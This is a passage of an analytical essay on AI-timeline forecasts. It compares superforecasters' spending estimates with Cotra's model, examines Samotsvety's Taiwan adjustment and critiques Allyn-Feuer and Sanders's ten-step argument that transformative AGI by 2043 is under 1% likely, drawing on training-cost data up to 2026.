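| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computing required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Model's probability by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| Model's probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
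| Model's probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

A doubling time of 8.4 years means growth of about 9% a year. Between 2024 and 2050 there is time for about three doublings:

$35 million × 2^(26 ÷ 8.4) ≈ $300 million

At Cotra's doubling time, spending on a single run would double ten times between 2025 and 2050, from $1 billion to about $1 trillion. But she caps it at 1% of the output of the largest national economy, which would be roughly $500 billion in 2050 if US output grows at 3% a year, as she assumes. The cap is still more than 1,600 times the superforecasters' figure. Hadshar finds that growth in spending accounts for more of the difference in the model's output than any other input the tournament covered.

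With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moves from Cotra's 2050 to about 2090, though Hadshar's other post, on timelines, gives about 2080. In 2022 Cotra revised her own median to 2040.

Some other differences come from the wording of the questions. The organisers asked for retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for large companies' discounts. Question 48 covered efficiency at recognising images, which Cotra expects to improve faster than efficiency at training a general system. Hadshar corrected for this by lengthening the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, which hardly changed the model's output.

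The superforecasters never forecast how much computing transformative AI would require, so this analysis assumes Cotra's estimate, and the model is very sensitive to it. If the true requirement is near the low end of her range, even the small budgets the superforecasters predicted are compatible with very short timelines.

The result holds in a second model. Hadshar put the forecasts into the Direct Approach, a 2023 model by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and spending in AI. It estimates the computing requirement from how AI systems have improved with scale rather than from biology. The model gives transformative AI a 70% chance by 2050 with Epoch's inputs and 38% with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending is again the main reason for the difference. Epoch assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, compared with 6% to 11% for the superforecasters.

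### Whether the teams carried these reasons into their dates

Team 337 doesn't seem to have used its argument about a national project when it forecast AGI. In the passages that Hadshar quotes on the date questions, the team argues that predictions about AI have usually been too optimistic, citing the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019. It uses this to defend low probabilities of Bostrom affirming AGI, close to 0% by 2030 and between 15% and 40% by 2050. The team doesn't mention a public project or a race with China in these passages, although either could have been a reason to give higher probabilities.

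The organisers' summary adds to the imbalance. Its list of reasons for longer timelines includes three passages from questions 45 and 46, two about unsustainable spending and the one about legislation and pushback. Its list of reasons for shorter timelines includes only one, about quantum computing. Neither list includes Team 337's national project, so someone who read only the summary on AGI dates would not learn that a government might increase budgets.

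The superforecasters also seem not to have derived their AGI dates from their spending forecasts. Cotra's model, run with the superforecasters' inputs, gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with the 3.8% they gave in the survey. They may have doubted that computing was the main obstacle, or answered with the survey's stricter definition in mind. Either way, changing their spending forecasts might have had little effect on their AGI dates.

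A median would hide a national project in any case. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the largest run in 2050 costs around $300 million, and a 20% chance that a state project spends hundreds of billions. The median barely changes, because most of the probability is still on the low figure. The chance of transformative AI changes more. Using the model's 20% for the first world and, as a rough stand-in, Cotra's 46% for the second, it becomes

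0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 46% = 16% + 9.2% ≈ 25%

Anyone who put only the median budget into the model would get 20% and lose the five points. (The 46% is somewhat too high for this purpose, since Cotra also assumed that chip prices would fall faster.)

The forecasters could have accounted for a state project in the upper end of their ranges. But the typical superforecaster's 95th percentile for spending grew by only 11% a year, or about 15-fold between 2024 and 2050. Even from a starting point several times the median, spending would reach a few billion dollars at most, far below the cost of a modern Manhattan Project. So the typical superforecaster either gave such a project less than a 5% chance by 2050 or didn't consider it. Team 337's "not small" was an unusual view and had little influence even on the spending forecasts.

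### What developers have spent since 2022

Training costs for models released in 2023 had already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for 2024. *Charted*, a table of estimated training costs adjusted for inflation, lists $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the latter more than five times the forecast.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. That is about half of what Cotra expected by 2025 and 14 times what the superforecasters expected by 2024. At the growth rate the superforecasters expected, the largest training run would have reached $490 million in about 2056.

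Epoch AI describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but a developer may have paid for a larger one without publishing the details. Cotra expected unreleased models to cost two to eight times as much as the most expensive published ones. Estimates like these spread the price of the chips over their working life, so they are much lower than the cost of building a data centre.

Cotra set the starting level too high but the growth rate too low. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive known training run in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that it has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, a little over three years earlier. That means doubling about once a year, compared with every 2.5 years for Cotra and every 8.4 years for the superforecasters. It is also slightly faster than the top of the range in Epoch's 2023 model.

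Most spending on computing goes to work other than the largest training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and only about a tenth of it paid for the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. Team 340 had suggested that total spending could rise a good deal while each experiment stayed small. It was right about the total, but the individual runs grew as well.

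Company budgets have grown faster still. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending has roughly quadrupled each year, and OpenAI's has tripled.

### Commerce, governments or a crisis

Companies paid for all these training runs. xAI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all compete for customers and investors, and none of the runs was part of a government programme like the one team 337 described. Commerce is therefore by far the most likely source of the growth that the superforecasters missed. Governments may still have helped, for example with energy supplies or support for chip factories, and some investors may care about staying ahead of China. Estimates of training costs can't show how much either contributed.

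Cotra's reasoning supports the same conclusion, because she projected a budget far above the superforecasters' without assuming a war or a state programme. She based it on what companies could afford. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and she thought a large technology company might be able to borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion for a project as promising as transformative AI. She used the Manhattan and Apollo projects only as a guide to the maximum.

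A crisis explains even less. In 2022, people expected the fall in technology shares to reduce spending, and it made Cotra herself a little less confident of a $1 billion training run by 2025. Meta and Google, the two companies that team 336 named as cutting costs, did cut them, but not in AI. They soon paid for some of the most expensive training runs of the period. Google spent $192 million on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Meta spent $170 million on Llama 3.1 in 2024.

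The superforecasters therefore underestimated spending mainly because they expected costs to stay near their 2022 level, when companies had both the money and a reason to spend it. Team 336 had written that reason down in its sentence about rich competitors. Overlooking governments mattered less, since a forecaster who had added a national project to the list of reasons, and given it a realistic chance of starting by 2024, would still have forecast far too little spending.

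Commercial investment may not be enough to fund the next stage of growth in spending. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is close to the scale of the state megaprojects that Cotra used as her upper limit, although Epoch's figure may include more than the computing for a single training run. Epoch says the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend include a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy, as well as AI that automates much of its own research. A government could also add its own money to commercial investment, and Epoch thinks a unified national project could speed up AI progress very substantially.

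## Samotsvety's forecasts and the Taiwan adjustment

In January 2023, three months after the XPT closed, eight members of the forecasting team Samotsvety published their AGI timelines with about a page of explanation. They considered Taiwan's effect on the date of AGI and gave a rough figure for its size, whereas XPT teams had mentioned Taiwan only when discussing chip prices.

### The team and its record

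Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety to compete in CSET-Foretell, a forecasting tournament later renamed INFER. *Team achievements* lists the team's relative score as −0.912 in 2020, compared with −0.062 for the next team, and −3.259 in 2021, compared with −0.889. Lower relative scores are better, as with Brier scores. On the public site Good Judgment Open, the members who list a score have Brier scores 18% to 37% below the median. The team also won a large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

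The founders mostly invited people with strong forecasting records, but added some through social connections. Samotsvety (2022) acknowledges that this tilts the group towards effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI. About five of the forecasters had some expertise in AI.

Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) acknowledge in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* that the team's track record is limited evidence of how well it can forecast AGI, because it comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. They also note that members who find AI interesting may have been more likely to take part. Epoch AI, which asked for the 2023 update, rated Samotsvety's forecast the best of the judgement-based ones in its review of AI timelines, though it did not necessarily endorse the forecast's conclusions.

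### The 2022 forecasts

Eleven members had answered an earlier set of questions in September 2022. Lifland, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, removed the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The geometric mean of the odds for forecasts of 10% and 50% gives 25%, while a simple average of the two forecasts gives 30%. He also calculated a separate figure for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined.

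| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The second and third rows allow a rough estimate of how much catastrophe mattered. These questions defined AGI much as the XPT's follow-up survey did, which brings it close to transformative AI. If the two are the same thing, the difference between 81% and 73% comes from worlds in which a catastrophe happens first:

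73% = (1 − e) × 81%, so e ≈ 10%

The figures for the five give almost the same result. The 10% is only approximate, because the definitions differ a little and the trimming may have removed different people from each question.

The post contains no rationales because the forecasters didn't have time to write them. The catastrophe condition is part of the questions, not a reason anyone gave for a date, so it doesn't count as a mention.

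### The January 2023 forecast

For the update, the group defined the arrival of AGI as the moment someone develops a system that can pass a Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and the human participants try to prove that they are human. The human participants answer knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the human participants. Because judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had become very capable and valuable, the organisers told forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

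| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| **Mean** | **31%** | **63%** | **81%** | **2041** |

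F8 and F9 pull the average date back. Six of the eight expected AGI to be more likely than not by 2039 or earlier.

Yagudin and colleagues describe the 2022 figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That fits the forecast for 2100, which rose from 73% to 81%, but the nearer-term forecast changed much more. In September 2022 the group gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042, and four months later it expected the probability to reach 50% in 2041. Differing definitions of AGI may explain some of the change, since a machine could pass a Turing test without transforming the world.

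The post attributes the change to more time spent thinking about AI, more time using the latest systems, and a different way of reasoning. Some members still gave weight to general rules such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failed attempts. After n years without success, the rule gives

chance of success within the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

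If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a field of research, the rule gives AGI about a 10% chance by 2030. This calculation doesn't account for wars or laws. The group had since moved towards imagining progress year by year, including the probability of a slowdown and of a war between China and Taiwan. It therefore mentioned these two delaying factors while explaining why it now expected AGI sooner. Members seem to have added them because the new method required thinking about particular years, not because they had become more worried about interruptions.

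### The outside events in the text

Samotsvety considered "the probability of a slowdown" but doesn't say what would cause it. Governments could restrict AI, developers could choose to pause, or larger models could stop improving. Only the first two are external factors. The phrase is too vague to count as a mention of one, though a more generous reader could list it under deliberate slowdown.

**War.** A Taiwan conflict is the only outside event to which the group attaches a number.

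Two forecasters, F1 and F6, could not name a year by which AGI would be 90% likely, because both put the chance that it ever arrives at between 80% and 90%. They think a catastrophe might permanently prevent it. F6 adds that this risk grows as people use more advanced AI, for example in the command of nuclear weapons, because the AI could itself cause the catastrophe.

Despite this, F1 and F6 have the two earliest medians in the table, 2034 and 2035. As in the XPT, the risk of catastrophe barely changes the median. It has more effect on the forecast for 2100, though the method of combining forecasts can hide that effect. David Atkinson, who was updating Epoch AI's review, replied to Yagudin and colleagues with an alternative method that fits a smooth curve to each person's answers. His figures for 2030 and 2050 are slightly lower than the group's, at 28% and 59%, but his figure for 2100 is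 89% instead of 81%. The curves he used (gamma distributions) always approach 100%, so they leave no room for a catastrophe that permanently rules out AGI, which probably explains part of the difference.

In this text, the group mentions two delaying factors, war and catastrophe, or three if the slowdown is counted, and no accelerating ones. It doesn't mention a recession, public backlash, national mobilization, a race between states, or regulation. One reader raised regulation in a comment, but only as a reason why an AI that had already passed the test might have little economic effect.

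The post also mentions that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. The group lists this with new applications as fresh information about AI progress, rather than as an accelerating factor. It was an ordinary commercial investment, not a response to a war or other crisis. The talks contrast with what the XPT team had written a few months earlier about the end of "easy money".

### What "20% more likely" means

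In a footnote, Samotsvety says its 2030 forecasts depend significantly on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan in time to matter. Without a blockade or invasion, the group considers AGI by 2030 "roughly 20% more likely", but calls this estimate highly uncertain. The 20% could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points.

As a ratio, it raises the forecast by a fifth:

31% × 1.2 = 37.2%

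The published 31% is an average of worlds with and without trouble. If q is the chance of trouble and x is the chance of AGI by 2030 when trouble occurs, then

31% = (1 − q) × 37.2% + q × x

The chance of a Taiwan conflict (q) has to be at least 16.7%, because the chance of AGI by 2030 given a conflict (x) can't be negative. If q is 25%, scenarios without a conflict contribute 0.75 × 37.2% = 27.9% to the overall forecast of 31%. Scenarios with a conflict have to contribute the remaining 3.1 points, so x is 3.1% ÷ 0.25 = 12.4%. A conflict would then cut the chance of AGI by 2030 by two-thirds, from 37.2% to 12.4%.

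Read as percentage points, the footnote raises the forecast from 31% to 51%, and q has to be at least 39%.

| Chance of Taiwan trouble | AGI by 2030 given trouble, as a ratio | AGI by 2030 given trouble, as percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0% | Impossible |
| 25% | 12.4% | Impossible |
| 40% | 21.7% | 1% |
| 50% | 24.8% | 11% |

These minimums assume that AGI never arrives before 2030 in a world with a conflict. But the members on average gave AGI a 10% chance by 2026, and a war that starts in 2028 can't prevent AGI that has already arrived. If x is 10% for this reason, the chance of trouble is about 23% on the ratio reading and 49% on the other.

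The ratio reading is much more plausible. "20% more likely" ordinarily means a ratio, and this reading implies a risk of conflict that a worried but reasonable forecaster might have estimated in 2023. The other reading implies that the group thought a blockade or invasion within seven years was about as likely as not. It also implies a 51% chance of AGI by 2030 if there were no conflict, although no member's forecast was above 40%.

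A third possibility is that the group was comparing a world with trouble to a world without it, rather than to the published 31%. With a 25% chance of trouble, the forecast would be about 27% if trouble occurred and 32% if it didn't. The risk of war would then lower the overall forecast by little more than one point, which hardly fits the statement that the forecast depends on it significantly.

On the ratio reading, the risk of conflict lowers the forecast for 2030 by 6.2 points. The group's probability rises by about 1.7 points a year between 2030 and 2041, so the published forecast reaches 37.2% three to four years later than it would with no risk over Taiwan. This is a substantial effect for one factor, but it is about the same size as the disagreement within the group, whose members' forecasts for 2030 had a standard deviation of seven points. The forecast was also rough. The 95% interval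 for the year when AGI becomes 90% likely begins in 2008, because the group calculated all its intervals with the same simple formula.

Samotsvety's text describes war only as a cause of delay, whereas the XPT's team 339 noted that a war might start an arms race. The 20% is a net effect, so some members may have considered a wartime AI programme and judged the loss of chips more important. That would be a sensible judgement for 2030, because a government that had lost access to Taiwan's factories would have only a few years to replace them. By 2050 it would have had time to build factories and run a large programme. The footnote gives no adjustment for 2050 or 2100, the dates for which the accelerating effect matters most.

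### Superforecasters on the same report

Before the 2022 forecasts, Samotsvety had spent several weekly meetings on a report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, about whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity's survival. Most of the forecasters had read it, and the rest had at least skimmed it or watched a presentation. Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to review the same report. They worked alone, then discussed their answers with one another and with other superforecasters, and gave final forecasts in May 2023.

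In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compares the superforecasters' answers with his own. His first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 80%, compared with his 65%. Their initial answers ranged from 5% to 91.5%. But they put the overall risk of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at 1%, compared with his original 5%.

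The superforecasters also forecast AGI directly:

| | Samotsvety, September 2022 | Good Judgment, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by about the start of 2043 | 32% | 12% |
| AGI by 2070 | – | 40% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 60% |

Samotsvety's probability for 2043 was nearly three times as high, even though both groups had studied the same report. The risk over Taiwan is unlikely to explain this 20-point gap, because Samotsvety estimated that it changed the probability for 2030 by about six points.

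The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that it would be possible to build APS systems by a given year, but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then, probably because they thought AGI was harder. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ but doubts that they differ enough to justify so large a gap. A ban on AI could in principle explain part of it, since a world that could build AGI but had outlawed it would count only towards the first forecast. But the superforecasters also gave a 90% chance that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems.

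Carlsmith's account gives the superforecasters' numbers but not their reasons for particular dates, so it adds no mentions of delaying or accelerating factors. Seventeen of the 21 superforecasters allowed Good Judgment to publish their reviews. Carlsmith suspects that successful forecasters' main advantage may be in how they weigh considerations rather than in which ones they think of. If so, two groups could list the same wars and laws and still publish very different dates.

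### Later forecasts of the interruptions themselves

Some of Samotsvety's best forecasters now work with Sentinel, an organisation that watches for global catastrophes and prepares emergency responses. Sentinel deliberately keeps to shorter timescales, where human judgement works best. In a typical question from Sempere (2026), the forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year. Samotsvety itself returned to catastrophes in October 2024, when seven of its forecasters estimated the chances of different disasters killing more than a million people in a single year.

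In mid-2025, Sentinel put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2027 at 11.5% if Japan said it would not intervene, and at 22% if Donald Trump or his defence secretary said the same of the United States. Such announcements would presumably make an invasion more likely, so the forecasters' figure without them was probably lower. The 2023 footnote also covered blockades and a longer period. A total risk of around 23% is therefore plausible, but 49% would be very hard to reconcile with these later estimates.

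Sentinel has also forecast regulation, which the 2023 text does not mention. In 2026, Sentinel gave a 60% chance that the United States would have binding legislation or an executive order explicitly addressing AI risks by the end of the year. Many measures of this kind, such as a duty to report accidents, would hardly slow AI. A pause would slow it, but Sentinel gave only a 5.2% chance that the US Senate would succeed in pausing AI development before 2029 without a treaty with China. If a pause took 30 percentage points off the chance of AGI by some year, a 5.2% chance of a pause would lower the forecast by about 1.6 points, a quarter of the Taiwan adjustment.

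With a treaty, the chance of a pause rises to 19%. The forecasters probably think fear of falling behind China is one of the main obstacles to a pause. Geopolitical racing can therefore bring AGI forward by making a deliberate slowdown less likely, even without new money or a new government programme. A forecaster who writes only that a pause is improbable may already have taken the race into account.

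A different group of forecasters has considered national mobilization. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organisers asked who would build the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming it was developed in the United States by 2035. On average, participants gave a 34% chance to a project led by the US government, and the professional forecasters alone gave 28%. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and acquired the finished model for its own purposes.

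These probabilities are higher than the 23% risk of a Taiwan conflict implied by Samotsvety's footnote. But participants were asked who would build the system if it arrived by 2035, not whether a government project would make it arrive sooner. A government that took over a company's nearly finished model would qualify without having sped up development.

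## Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: a forecast that multiplies in five delays

Samotsvety gave a rough figure for one outside event, a conflict over Taiwan. Five months later, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave figures for five kinds of interruption and multiplied them into their forecast of 0.4%. They wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, an essay competition. It presents two people's argument, so it deserves less weight than a tournament result.

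Sanders has a doctorate in physics and won about $4,200 in the XPT. He had also forecast for SciCast, a science and technology tournament with questions such as when Amazon would offer drone delivery. One of the authors, evidently Sanders, answered critics on the Effective Altruism Forum in a discussion titled *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. He wrote that he wouldn't put too much weight on his forecasting success, which he attributed to common sense, time and luck.

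The forecast is low partly because the contest's definition requires AI to do nearly all human work at human cost or less. A superhuman system that costs more than the people it replaces would not qualify, nor would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. Sanders says he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for AI that was merely as smart as people, or that doubled the size of the world economy. Their 0.4% is not directly comparable with Samotsvety's median of 2041, which was for a machine that passes a Turing test.

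### Ten steps and their product

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the path to AGI into ten steps and estimate each on the assumption that all the earlier ones have succeeded. With a vertical bar meaning "given that", the calculation begins

chance of AGI by 2043 = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

| Step, to be completed by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
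| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
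| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The five delays alone multiply to

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 38%

so the authors think that at least one of them is more likely than not to put AGI out of reach by 2043. Yet without any of the delays the forecast would be only 1.06%. The technical and economic steps had already brought it down that far. Removing the $25 step by itself, and keeping every war, law and pandemic, would raise the forecast to 2.5%. That one estimate about running costs does more than twice as much to lower the total as all five delays together.

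The probability of the $25 step is so low because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think software and hardware together have to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient. On algorithms, Sanders says that twenty years is a short time, that easier problems are taking longer, and that AI scientists have often been overconfident. On learning, he points to self-driving cars. An AI can play millions of games of Go against itself because a computer can simulate the board perfectly and score the game instantly. No simulation of traffic is that good, so companies have to send out fleets with human supervisors, and extra chips can't speed up the cars' experience of real roads.

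The forecast gives robots 60%, partly because human bodies repair themselves, last for decades and use very little energy. Sanders also notes that remotely operated robots are rare, although many people would gladly control one for a dollar an hour. He reasons that if robots lacked only intelligence, employers would already be hiring those people.

### How the authors priced the delays

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2043, so they put the chance of derailment by war at 30%. They give a severe depression a 10% chance of happening and a 50% chance of derailing AGI if it does. For pandemics, they multiply two 95% chances of avoiding derailment to get about 90%.

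War and regulation are the largest of the five delays, at 30% each. The war figure lowers the forecast by 30%, compared with about 17% for Samotsvety's Taiwan adjustment, but it covers twenty years instead of seven and isn't limited to Taiwan. The regulation figure is harder to check against other forecasts. Sentinel's 5.2% chance of a Senate pause before 2029 covers a much shorter period and only one kind of law. Still, 30% is a strong claim, because a law that slowed AI for a year or two would not normally delay AGI beyond the twenty-year period.

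How much a delay matters depends on how long before 2043 AGI would otherwise have arrived. A war that delays AGI by three years could move it from 2034 to 2037, which is still in time, or from 2041 to 2044, which is too late. Sanders makes this point when a critic he addresses as Paul asks whether he and Allyn-Feuer think a war between China and Taiwan makes AGI impossible. They don't think so. Their percentages are the chances that an event pushes AGI past 2043, and they think most wars, pandemics and depressions would not. But because they consider AGI so hard, they expect it to arrive near the end of the period, if at all, leaving few years to absorb a delay.

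The 38% therefore depends on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own view of the technology. A forecaster who gives the five technical steps a 50% chance can't just multiply by 38% to get 19%, because on that forecaster's view AGI would probably arrive years before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower the odds of derailment. If the risks are spread evenly over the two decades, the chance of avoiding all five for the first ten years is the square root of 38%, or about 61%.

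### Where acceleration could enter

Under the counting rule, the paper has four delaying mentions: regulation, war, economic downturn and other catastrophe. The last covers both pandemics and harm done by AI. The paper has no accelerating mentions, and rivalry between states appears only as a source of delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect rising investment and AI tools to speed up the work, but include these effects in the technical steps. For example, the 46% for chips and power may already reflect some government funding, though readers can't tell how much.

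The format makes it easy to leave out acceleration. Each line in the table is a probability, which can't exceed 100%, so adding a line can only lower the overall probability or leave it unchanged. To account for an event that makes AGI more likely, a forecaster has to include it in the earlier estimates or add a separate multiplier that can exceed one.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a national AI programme on a wartime scale, and that such a programme would triple the chance of AGI by 2043. The multiplier is

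0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.4

and the forecast rises from 0.40% to 0.56%. To cancel all five delays, the programme would have to make AGI about nine times as likely. The omission therefore hardly matters to the paper's conclusion. It would matter much more to a forecaster with a technical estimate of 30% or 40%, for whom a multiplier of 1.4 is worth more than ten percentage points.

Paul points out the same gap. He sees the 70% for war as a consideration that lengthens timelines rather than a separate step that has to succeed, and says it would make sense to list considerations that shorten timelines too. He agrees that disruptions tend to slow technology more than they speed it up, but adds that they also tend to raise tiny probabilities because they make the future less certain.

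### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of forecasts like this one often cite the multiple-stage fallacy, an error that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or 1.6% overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

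Yudkowsky's main explanation, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people don't really imagine the earlier successes when they estimate a later stage. A Trump who had won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind at the start. People are also reluctant to write down high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that the markets' figure corresponded to something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention, which might both have sounded overconfident. But a forecaster who refuses to give probabilities this high can make anything look nearly impossible by adding stages.

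Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and discuss whether their framework is a trick. As a check, they apply it to 2100 and get 41%, so the method doesn't always produce a tiny number. The ten steps have to average about 91% to reach that figure, compared with 58% for 2043, which shows that they are willing to give high probabilities when there is enough time.

The check doesn't show that the estimates for 2043 are right, and small errors in them compound quickly. If each failure is half as likely as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate, a 60% chance of success becomes 80%, 16% becomes 58% and 95% becomes 97.5%. The product of all the estimates is then 12%, thirty times the published forecast. None of the new probabilities is obviously unreasonable, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that getting above 10% seems to require unreasonably high ones.

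*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone can make an event look likely by listing many separate ways it could happen. A critic would make this mistake by answering Allyn-Feuer and Sanders with ten possible national programmes and breakthroughs, each given a moderate chance.

### Whether the steps are separate

Paul's more serious complaint is that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very good algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and a very capable AI could get useful work out of mediocre robots. He compares the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring all five to be above average. That gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, but the correct answer is 50% if each quantity is equally likely to fall above or below its own average.

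Sanders replies that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, not independent of them. Some would be far lower otherwise, he says, because progress towards AGI would speed up the later steps. Paul answers that this doesn't help, because a framework that requires every step to succeed still leaves out cases where one step fails but another more than makes up for it.

Paul is largely right about this, though he withdrew part of his criticism when he saw that the paper does consider algorithms much more efficient than the brain. The steps also overlap. Sanders explains the 60% for algorithms as the chance that we will have algorithms that can learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". The 40% step also covers learning time, and the 16% step also covers computing cost. A reader unsure where one step ends and the next begins could easily count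 the same difficulty twice. Another commenter thought that the algorithms of 2023 would have about an 80% chance of producing AGI if developers could train with 10⁵⁰ operations. No one could build a machine that could do that many, but the example shows why it is hard to estimate the odds for algorithms separately from the odds for computing.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a better answer about chips and power in the same Forum discussion. They suppose that training an early AGI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations. The chip factories and power stations needed for that training must be built before the AGI exists, so only its predecessors can help build them, such as specialised AI or a human-level system that is too expensive to use widely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that these predecessors will cause an explosion in physical construction.

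Both sides agree that their biggest disagreement is about how fast AI can improve AI. Paul expects automated research to arrive before AI can do every physical job, and then to shorten the remaining steps. In his view, an AI that learned no faster per hour of experience than a person, but ran ten times as fast, could gain twenty years of research experience in two. Sanders concedes that if AI improves itself quickly, the paper's probabilities will look too low and too independent of one another.

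### The estimate in 2026

When the paper appeared, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $4 billion a quarter. It reached $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune (August 2026) in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. The paper put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion. By the end of July 2026, the company's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted by Reuters (August 2026) in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. This growth makes 46% look low for chips and power, though part of the rise in revenue comes from higher prices rather than greater output.

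The paper also predicts that nobody will train a trillion-dollar model by 2030, and that prediction still looks safe. If the cost of the largest known training run doubles every year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will reach about $16 billion in 2030.

On self-improvement, the evidence now supports Paul more than it did. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

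All this makes a forecast below 1% hard to defend, because it requires several low technical estimates to all be right. But this doesn't show that AI will do nearly all physical work for $25 an hour by 2043, and progress in software is weak evidence about robots. The last three years have changed the odds of the delays much less. If the risks are spread evenly over time, the chance of avoiding all five until 2043 has risen from 38% to about 44%.

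The delays would remove more percentage points from the forecast if the technical estimates were higher. In the paper they remove less than one point, lowering the forecast from 1.06% to 0.40%. If every technical failure and every delay were half as likely, the technical steps would multiply to 19%, and the delays would remove seven points despite being less likely.

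## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel on what would enable or block AGI

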